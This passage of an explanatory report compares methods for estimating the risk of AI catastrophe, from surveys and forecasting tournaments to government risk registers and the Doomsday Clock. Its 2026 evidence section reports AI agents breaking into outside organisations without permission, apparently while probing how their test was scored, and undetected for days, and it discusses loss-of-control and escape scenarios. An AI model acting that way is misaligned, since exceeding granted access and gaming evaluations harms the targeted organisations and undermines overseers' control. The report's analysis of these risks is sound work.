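- Cᶜ means that the catastrophe does not happen, and P(E ∩ Cᶜ) is the probability of a permanent outcome without it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of avoiding a permanent outcome after one is 90%, and the chance that a permanent outcome occurs without a catastrophe is 2%. The total risk of a permanent outcome is 0.10 × (1 − 0.90) + 0.02 = 0.03, or 3%. An assessor who considered only catastrophes would report 1% and miss two thirds of the risk.

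The equation holds for any probabilities, because every possible future either includes the catastrophe or does not. Sienicki and Sienicki supply no numbers of their own. Both terms cover all three outcomes, so they do not separate extinction from disempowerment. For instance, a catastrophe that left people permanently powerless would count in the first term.

The equation's first term can also include scenarios in which the catastrophe did not cause the loss of influence. In Critch and Tsimerman's starvation story, people lose their influence before the mass deaths begin, but the story would still count in that term because a catastrophe occurs. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the equation covers only which events occur together, so causes have to be argued separately.

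RAND's findings fit into only part of this scheme. RAND asked whether anyone would survive, so its finding on nuclear weapons supports a high chance that humanity would avoid extinction after a nuclear war. Q_cat could be much lower, because survivors might never rebuild. Routes to extinction that RAND did not study would also have to be ruled out.

Q_cat can fall even when the world becomes safer, so judging a safeguard by Q_cat alone can be misleading. The 10% chance of catastrophe above consists of a 9% chance of one from which humanity would recover and a 1% chance of one from which it would not. Suppose a new safeguard cuts these to 4% and 0.8%. Both kinds of catastrophe become less likely, but Q_cat falls from 90% to about 83% because the safeguard mainly prevents the recoverable ones.

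### What the evidence from 2026 adds

Assessors can watch for RAND's four requirements as AI develops. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents show that AI agents can reach real computer systems without permission, which makes RAND's requirement for access look easier to meet than it did in 2025. But the requirement concerns systems that control dangerous physical equipment, and breaking into a software company falls far short of controlling weapons or a chemical industry.

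METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. This finding supports Sienicki and Sienicki's argument that a system can do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. The attack provides no evidence of an objective to cause extinction, and it does not show that such a system would go on to kill people, let alone pursue the last survivors.

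Evidence on persuasion has also become stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show a change in behaviour as well as in opinion, but giving to charity is a small and acceptable act. An AI that wanted help with a catastrophe might have to deceive many people for months or years, including some whose job was to look for signs of danger. It could perhaps do so by giving each person a harmless-looking task, but an experiment on donations doesn't test that.

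Neither the incidents nor the persuasion study provides evidence on whether an AI could survive without people to maintain it. The agents ran on computers that people powered and repaired, and OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that researchers measure intermediate steps, such as the chance that someone detects dangerous behaviour while there is still time to stop it. RAND's scenarios assume that an AI would have to hide its actions for a long time, and the attack on Hugging Face is a discouraging example of how long detection can take. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. One case cannot establish a detection rate, and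 an attempt to take over weapons or factories might attract attention sooner.

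## How do surveys and forecasting tournaments produce probabilities for AI?

Assessors who go beyond scenarios and publish probabilities nearly always get them by asking AI researchers, AI risk specialists or experienced forecasters. The results depend heavily on whom they ask, how they word the question and how they average the replies.

### Ten methods and their grades

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) examined 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. They graded ten methods for estimating such probabilities on four criteria: rigour (how well the method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles and reports doubt), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and utility (how far the results help policymakers).

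| Method | How it produces a probability | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from general facts, such as our place in human history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Counts past events or fits a curve to them | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Works back from a failure to the combinations of causes behind it | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
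| Bayesian networks | Does the same, but allows causes to affect one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | Extends a large existing model, for example of the climate | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person states a number | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averages many people's numbers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
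| Weighted surveys | Gives some people's numbers more weight, for example for past accuracy | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Trains experts, or has them compare reasons and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Lets people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The grades are informal, and the reviewers were less sure of several of the medium grades. No method does well on everything, and the methods graded highest for rigour are the hardest to use.

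The same method can also produce very different estimates depending on who uses it. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Philosophers have likewise reached conflicting estimates with the "doomsday argument", which assumes that we live at an unremarkable point in human history and infers that nearly all of that history is unlikely to lie ahead. One version gives less than a 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, while another gives a 20% chance that it will die out within a century.

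Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on opinion, including all of the sources on AI. The other methods need information that isn't yet available for AI. Extrapolation needs a record of past catastrophes, adaptation needs a trusted scientific model to start from, and fault trees need a full list of possible failures, which nobody has for a general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues add that the standard methods for measuring cyber risk fit AI attackers poorly because they assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly.

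Relying on expert judgement is not a flaw in itself, since other sciences do so where data are scarce. Averaging many opinions can cancel out individual errors, but only if those errors are independent. AI researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they may share errors that averaging cannot remove. Beard and colleagues found that few of the people who offered estimates had practised giving calibrated ones, though a few hours of training can help. They recommended more structured methods for AI in particular, including the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds.

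### Counting similar cases

Another approach is to count what happened in a reference class, the forecasters' term for a set of similar cases. Freitas-Groff tried this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of superhuman ability in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, published the essay as a second-prize winner in a contest to challenge its own thinking about AI. Schukraft (2023) warned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, so the estimate is Freitas-Groff's, not the organisation's.

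The reference class with the most weight is the arrival of a species much more intelligent than the others. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomers, the rate of extinction is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average for a great ape is 50% ÷ 8, or about 6%. Across all 450 or so species of primate, it is about 0.1%. All three calculations use the same fossil record and differ only in which species they count as relevant newcomers.

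Past inventions make up another class. Some of them seemed threatening at the time, and none has wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which treats the extinction rate as unknown before any evidence comes in. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance of extinction from the next one is

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

With 10 such inventions the estimate is about 4.5%, and with 100 it is about 0.5% (both counts are hypothetical). The number of recorded extinctions must be zero, because nobody would have survived to record one. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the starting assumption and on how many past inventions someone considers threatening.

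Freitas-Groff also used asteroids and other known threats, defects in consumer products and incidents with existing AI systems as reference classes. Across all the classes, estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Two reasonable ways of averaging them give very different results. The ordinary mean of the fifty-year estimates is about 3.75%. The geometric mean, which is found by multiplying the values and taking a root, is more than 100 times smaller, at about 0.03%, because very small values pull it down.

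Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as a rough starting point that involves many judgement calls. It helps show what someone has to believe to reach a high estimate of extinction risk. The high estimates depend heavily on the comparison with what humans did to other animals, and anyone who rejects that comparison has much less reason to accept them. The exercise's estimates of how much of the resources people now control would pass to AGI range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. On these comparisons, humans are far more likely to lose control of much of the world than to die out.

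### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether experts and skilled forecasters would agree if they had good reasons to listen to each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about half of the 169 participants were experts in fields relevant to existential risk, and the rest were superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

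The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022. Participants competed in teams for cash prizes, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Such incentives work well for questions that a judge can settle within a few years. But nobody can judge a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize in 2022, and nobody would be alive to receive a prize for correctly forecasting extinction. The forecasting site Metaculus has the same problem with its question on human extinction, and asks users to answer in good faith.

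The two groups' median forecasts for AI by 2100 were far apart:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | About 0.4% | 3% |

The experts' medians are about six times the other group's for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that both groups thought roughly a fifth to a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of individual forecasters' ratios, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen.

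The experts and superforecasters hardly changed their estimates after months of argument. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* says the original plan was to pool the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill, which should have produced agreement but did not. The gap was even wider in a later Forecasting Research Institute study of 22 people who disagreed about AI, where the two groups' estimates were 20% and 0.12%.

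Open Philanthropy, which had funded work on AI risk for years, gave the institute a separate prize of $75,000 for the tournament. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The challenge came from the superforecasters' low estimates, so it matters how accurate those forecasters have since been.

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had predicted on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).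 The superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later occurred, compared with 24.6% from the experts.

Those two percentages cover only advances that happened. A forecaster who gives low probabilities to everything will look bad on such a list and good on a list of things that did not happen. The AI result still counts against the superforecasters, because both the size and the direction of their error are relevant to their view of the future. All the forecasts were made before ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

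This does not show that the experts' 3% is the better number, because the questions the institute has scored were about what AI would be able to do, and a person can expect rapid progress without expecting it to kill anyone. The superforecasters' record elsewhere is not much help either, because their advantage shrinks considerably on questions more than a year ahead. Beard and colleagues wrote before the tournament that there is no obvious way to tell how skill at short-range prediction relates to skill at long-range prediction.

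### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Beard and colleagues thought most AI surveys were done with little concern for statistical quality, but they called the first in this series an honourable exception.

The fourth round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 and reports answers the researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

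The main question on extreme harm asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. In 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part in the survey as a whole, the median for this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Because the question also covers disempowerment, a respondent who expected people to survive with no say in their future could have answered 50%, but many people who quote these figures describe them as the chance of extinction.

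The survey's 10% response rate leaves plenty of room for error. Across three versions of the question, 51% of those who answered gave a chance of at least 10%. That is about 760 people out of nearly 20,000 invited, and nobody knows what those who didn't answer think. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits the team could check, but they could not check how worried the non-respondents were. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

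Small changes in wording sometimes have little effect on the mean estimate, but they can change the share of respondents above a given threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the mean in the 2023 survey fell from 16.2% to 14.4% when the question was limited to the next 100 years. The figure should be lower, because the narrower question excludes later catastrophes. In 2024 the mean for the general question was almost the same as the mean for all three versions together (18.2%). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of 2023 respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

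The effect of wording is much larger for dates. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance by 2042. It also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2098. Occupations are largely made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't fully understand it, although the two definitions differ somewhat. AI Impacts had found the same kind of gap in earlier rounds. People can therefore cite the same survey as evidence that researchers expect such AI soon or that they don't expect it for a lifetime.

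A change in who is surveyed can look like a change in opinion. The largest shift to an earlier first date came between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six. But the questions stayed mostly the same and AI advanced a great deal in those fourteen months, so some of the shift probably reflects a real change in opinion.

In an extreme case, the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put an adapted version of the question to their audience. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure from 2023. The survey took place more than two years later, and the audience had chosen to attend. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space. Nobody can tell from the result how much each difference contributed.

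### What a median of 5% means

Suppose nine researchers give the following answers, which are invented:

0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but only one of the nine researchers gave that answer. Four gave lower estimates, one of them 500 times lower, and four gave higher ones. A headline that "researchers put the risk at 5%" would hide how widely they disagree. Real estimates vary at least as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists public estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

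The mean of the nine answers is about 17.6%, because the two highest make up three quarters of the total. If the person who said 2% changed their answer to 12%, the median would double from 5% to 10%, but the mean would rise by only about one percentage point, to 18.7%. In the real surveys, the median similarly rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Only 51% of respondents in 2024 gave 10% or more, so the median barely reached that figure. The doubling therefore doesn't show that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

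Neither average is simply the right one. If a decision-maker thought each of the nine people equally likely to be correct, the probability to act on would be the mean, since

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₉) ÷ 9

But one careless answer of 80% raises the mean by almost nine points, while it moves the median no more than an answer of 6% would. The median is the safer summary when some respondents may not have thought hard about their answers.

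Multiplying medians can also be misleading. Suppose three people estimate the chance that anyone builds superintelligent AI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 50%, 20% and 1%, respectively. The medians are 50% and 20%, which multiply to 10%. But the three people's own overall estimates are 5%, 10% and 0.9%, which have a median of 5%. Beard and colleagues warn that combining survey results this way can produce a risk estimate that the group as a whole does not believe.

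How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) point out that an insurer may need an accurate probability, while people who only want to agree that a danger deserves attention can use a lower limit. Seven of the nine invented researchers would accept that the risk is at least 1%. Rowe and Beard also observe that officials and journalists tend to reduce a range to a single number, often its midpoint, and treat that number as the prediction.

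### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the method that Beard and colleagues had recommended. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 people completed. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw the spread of answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and could then revise their answers. This is the MIT and Queensland study that put inequality and unemployment among the risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe.

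The experts rated the 24 risks in MIT's database, each covering only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who gave the levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would have a mean severity of 3.15 on a scale of 1 to 5, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 15%. They did this twice, first assuming no additional measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and then assuming sensible and affordable ones ("pragmatic mitigations").

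| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

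The order of these five means little, since the scores are almost equal and the intervals overlap. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different panel of similar experts, not how close the average is to the truth. False information ranked in the top five because experts expected it to do a good deal of harm short of catastrophe.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all tended to happen together, the combined chance could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for a combined chance, and they warn that the risks are probably linked. Some of the categories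 also overlap.

These figures are far above the tournament's, partly because the threshold for catastrophe is much lower, at a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cost more than that in a year. The change left a gap between the severe and catastrophic levels, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither. The thresholds for different kinds of harm are also not equivalent. A permanent authoritarian regime counts at the same level as a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues suggest that 100 million deaths might be a closer match.

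The choice of experts could also have raised the estimates. The panellists specialise in AI risk and have no forecasting record, and such specialists often give extreme long-range outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Some nominated themselves, and each rated the dangers they work on, which are likely the ones that worry them most. Some risks received only 34 ratings, and Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the sample. When everyone could choose three top concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, though it had ranked only twentieth for severity.

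The panel is also not independent of the other assessments. Many of the study's co-authors served as experts, and three co-authors, Chin, Jackson and ÓhÉigeartaigh, have published their own assessments. A high rating from this group therefore partly reflects what its members had already argued elsewhere.

After three rounds, the experts mostly agreed about who is very vulnerable to AI risks and who is mainly responsible for dealing with them. They still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The estimates with mitigations have a further weakness, because Saeri and colleagues described those measures in a single sentence and the experts may have imagined different policies.

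Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But they explain in a footnote that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A regulator who applied an engineering limit to them would be treating a panel's average opinion as a measured failure rate.

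## Where do official and business risk rankings place AI?

Business leaders, governments and scientists also publish rankings that place AI among dozens of other dangers, from floods to inflation. These rankings seldom give a probability for an AI catastrophe. The World Economic Forum ranks AI thirtieth over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The UK government scores 95 risks for likelihood and impact, but assesses AI separately and gives it no score. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the symbolic Doomsday Clock, lists AI among its reasons for alarm but does not say how much weight it gives AI.

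### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation that holds the annual Davos meeting, surveys leaders and experts from business, government, universities and civil society about global risks. More than 1,300 people gave their views on 33 risks for its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published on 14 January 2026. The entry for AI is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies".

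| Period | What respondents did | AI's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis | 8th |
| Next two years | Rated the severity of every risk | 30th |
| Next ten years | Rated the severity of every risk | 5th |

AI ranks eighth for 2026 but thirtieth for a period that includes 2026 because the two rankings come from different questions. For 2026, the World Economic Forum reports that 4% of respondents, about 50 people, chose AI, which was enough to place it eighth. A small, very worried group can therefore put a risk in the top ten. Everyone rates AI in the severity questions, so the same group has much less influence on the result.

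Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) reports that AI rises from thirtieth to fifth between the two horizons. This is the largest rise of any risk. Over ten years, only extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to Earth systems and misinformation rank higher. But ranks show only the order of the risks, so if many risks have similar severity scores, a small increase in one score can move that risk past many others.

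The survey question is also ambiguous. The World Economic Forum asked people to estimate "the likely impact (severity)" of each risk, so someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be terrible but very improbable could reasonably give it a high score or a low one. The survey also lacks the forecasting tournament's scoring, so nobody will check the answers against events. Its results are good evidence of what influential people worry about, but they only weakly support predictions about what will happen.

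World Ports' *World Economic Forum Releases Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) attributes AI's rise to anxiety about labour displacement, social disruption, security threats and gaps in governance. Respondents don't give reasons for their severity scores, so the ranking can't show how much of the rise comes from fear of unemployment. A respondent who expects mass redundancies and one who expects a rogue superintelligence both raise the score of the same entry. Inequality is a separate entry, ranked seventh on both horizons, and respondents who expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor might have scored that higher too. These concerns don't make job loss a catastrophe in the sense that some of the AI specialists gave the word.

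AI can also contribute to misinformation and cyber insecurity, which rank fourth and eighth over ten years. Adding these to the AI entry would double-count some harms, while counting only the AI entry would miss others. Comparisons with earlier years are also difficult. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), the only technological risks in the top ten in 2022 were cyber insecurity, seventh over two years, and "adverse tech advances", a much broader category than AI, eighth over ten.

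### The UN's measure of preparedness

The United Nations ran its own survey in 2024 with a risk institute at the National University of Singapore. More than 1,100 people in 136 countries judged how important 28 risks were, and also how well multilateral institutions had prepared for them. Importance combines likelihood and severity. The United Nations combines importance with lack of preparedness to find the greatest "vulnerabilities".

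If people rated a pandemic and an AI disaster as equally important, but believed that international bodies were much better prepared for the pandemic, AI would rank as the greater vulnerability. This ranking is useful to an official deciding where a new institution might help, because the most important risk may already have plenty of people working on it.

Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* reports eleven vulnerabilities and says environmental risks dominate the list of concerns. A summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, places AI and other frontier technologies among the top risks for those years.

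The preparedness scores are opinions too. Respondents did not inspect any emergency plans, and they judged only multilateral institutions, so a national body that tests AI models would not improve the score. The United Nations (2024) states in the questionnaire that it does not endorse any single definition of "global risk". The answers date from 2024, so they can't reflect AI systems or institutions that appeared later.

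### How the UK scores a risk

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified government assessment. The latest edition appeared on 14 July 2026. Its main readers are emergency planners, businesses and charities that may have to respond when something goes wrong.

Planners start with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk once they exclude highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the likelihood of that scenario at 5–25% and its impact at the highest level, "catastrophic". The percentage covers only this scenario, not every possible outbreak.

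The responsible department then scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and outside experts challenge the scores. Impact covers seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these examples of the scales:

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
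| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each band is about five times as wide as the one below it for likelihood and deaths, and ten times as wide for cost, so planners can put a rail accident and a pandemic on the same grid. Analysts estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two for malicious risks such as terrorism, because attackers' plans and abilities can change quickly. For malicious risks, they base the estimate on the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

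The different periods make likelihood scores on the grid hard to compare. Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a 4% chance of happening within two years, which scores 3. At the same rate, its chance over five years would be 1 − 0.96^2.5, or about 10%, which scores 4. The attack is therefore more likely than an accident with a 4% chance over five years, even though both score 3 and appear in the same column.

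### Why AI fits the grid badly

A reasonable worst case is hard to choose for a new risk. Planners can use past pandemics and floods to judge which extremes to exclude, but they have no record of AI catastrophes. A mild AI scenario has a higher likelihood and a lower impact than a severe one, so two teams could place "AI" in opposite corners of the grid even if they disagree only about which scenario to use.

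It is also unclear which period would apply to a loss of control. It need not involve a human attacker, which suggests the five-year period for accidents. But the two-year period is used for attacks because the threat changes quickly, and that reason applies at least as well to AI.

The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so an event that kills 1,001 people and one that kills everyone in the country both score 5. If the bands continued to widen by a factor of five, the death of the UK's roughly 69 million people would score 11. Scoring also focuses on domestic effects, so most victims of a worldwide catastrophe would barely affect the score. The grid therefore can't distinguish a bad accident from an existential catastrophe, although this matters little to a hospital planning for an emergency.

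The register covers "acute" risks, meaning distinct events that need an emergency response. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of human influence, therefore don't belong on its grid. The government classes such continuing problems as "chronic" risks and includes AI among them, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

### Where the UK has put AI

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes 26 long-term risks but does not score their likelihood or impact. It relies instead on evidence reviews, workshops about possible futures, and maps of how risks affect one another. The stated reason is that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual probabilistic assessment less effective.

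The entry on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, a possible arms race and the use of frontier models to design biological weapons. It treats job loss mainly as a problem for public finances and fairness. Automating office work could reduce income tax revenue, and repetitive jobs in finance and insurance are especially exposed. However, the government expects businesses to use AI alongside workers more than to replace them completely. Lost tax revenue is an early step in the gradual disempowerment argument, but the entry doesn't discuss the political consequences or include a loss-of-control scenario.

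In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control over AI. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) did not promise to include it, but replied that the AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already included it. The guide to the July edition of the National Risk Register still classes AI as a chronic risk.

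AI affects the grid indirectly, through other entries. The 2026 edition adds several technological risks, such as a cyberattack on data centres. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that such an attack has a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths. The government notes that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier to launch. It therefore treats AI as a risk amplifier, and deaths from an AI-enabled attack would count under cyberattacks.

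Classifying AI as a chronic risk makes sense for job loss and bias, but less sense for an AI agent that breaks into computer systems over a weekend. The UK published its register the day after OpenAI's agents ended their attack on Hugging Face, before the attack was public. The attack did far too little damage to qualify as a national emergency, but it was a distinct event with a beginning and an end, which is how the register defines an acute risk.

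A local emergency planner who works only from the risk grid may therefore never consider a loss of control over AI. Some of the planner's work would still help, because the government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as a power failure. For example, a backup generator works whether a storm, a criminal or an AI agent cut off the electricity, though it would not help anyone detect or stop the agent.

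For longer-range planning, ministers also have the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its five scenarios range from a "slow burn" to a rapid take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The office wants departments to test their policies against all five, much as RAND recommended for hazards with weak evidence.

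The United States took nearly the opposite approach, with Congress requiring AI to be assessed alongside nuclear war and asteroids, over 30 years rather than the two or five used in the British grid. However, the UK can update its register whenever the evidence changes, while the US assessments are a decade apart.

### The same scenario over five and thirty years

Suppose an AI agent escapes its operator's control and disables power and payments across the UK for two weeks, and more than 1,000 people die. The impact score is 5. Suppose also that the chance of this happening is 0.03% this year. If the chance stays the same, the probability over five years is

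1 − (1 − 0.0003)⁵ ≈ 0.15%

which gives a likelihood score of 1. The next table compares this scenario with a pandemic and a dam failure that also have an impact of 5. It applies the UK's five-year likelihood bands to 30 years as well, which the government does not do, and all the annual figures are invented.

| Scenario | Annual chance | Over 5 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 3% | 14% (score 4) | 60% (score 5) |
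| Dam failure | 0.1% | 0.5% (score 2) | 3% (score 3) |
| AI, constant chance | 0.03% | 0.15% (score 1) | 0.9% (score 2) |
| AI, chance doubles every five years | 0.03% at first | 0.15% (score 1) | 9% (score 4) |

If annual chances stay constant, AI ranks last over both periods. The longer period raises every score but doesn't change the order. AI overtakes the dam only if its annual chance grows as AI systems become more capable and more widely used, while the chance of a dam failure stays much the same. If better safeguards halved AI's annual chance every five years, its 30-year chance would be only about 0.3%, and it would stay in last place.

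So a five-year grid can rank AI correctly for the next five years and still be a poor guide to policies that take decades to work. The World Economic Forum's respondents seem to have reasoned similarly, since they ranked AI near the bottom over two years and near the top over ten.

A longer horizon would make common emergencies harder to tell apart. Any risk with an annual chance of 1% would have about a 26% chance over 30 years and get the highest likelihood score, so planners would need new bands. They would also have to guess how technology and society will change. In 2023 the UK extended the period for non-malicious risks from two years to five, a change that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed.

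### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists began in 1945 as a publication by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, and introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947. Midnight on the clock represents a human-made catastrophe. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, whose members specialise in nuclear weapons, climate, biology and new technologies, sets the clock each year in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes Nobel laureates.

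On 27 January 2026 the board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been. Its statement discusses AI alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. The board worries that armed forces are adopting AI, that people could use it to create biological weapons, and that it could spread false information and make the other dangers harder to deal with. It calls on the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command and control. In these examples AI mostly makes an existing danger worse.

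The seconds on the Doomsday Clock don't measure time or probability. The clock was first set at seven minutes to midnight because its designer, the artist Martyl Langsdorf, thought the position looked good. In 1991, after the Cold War, the board set it at 17 minutes, 12 times as far from midnight as the current 85 seconds, but nobody has calculated that catastrophe is now 12 times as likely. The board has no formula for converting a treaty, a war or a new AI model into seconds, and the setting isn't a forecast of when catastrophe might come.

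The board also combines every danger into a single clock setting, so nobody can work out how many of the four seconds lost in 2026 were due to AI. If AI became safer while relations between nuclear powers got worse, the hands might not move.

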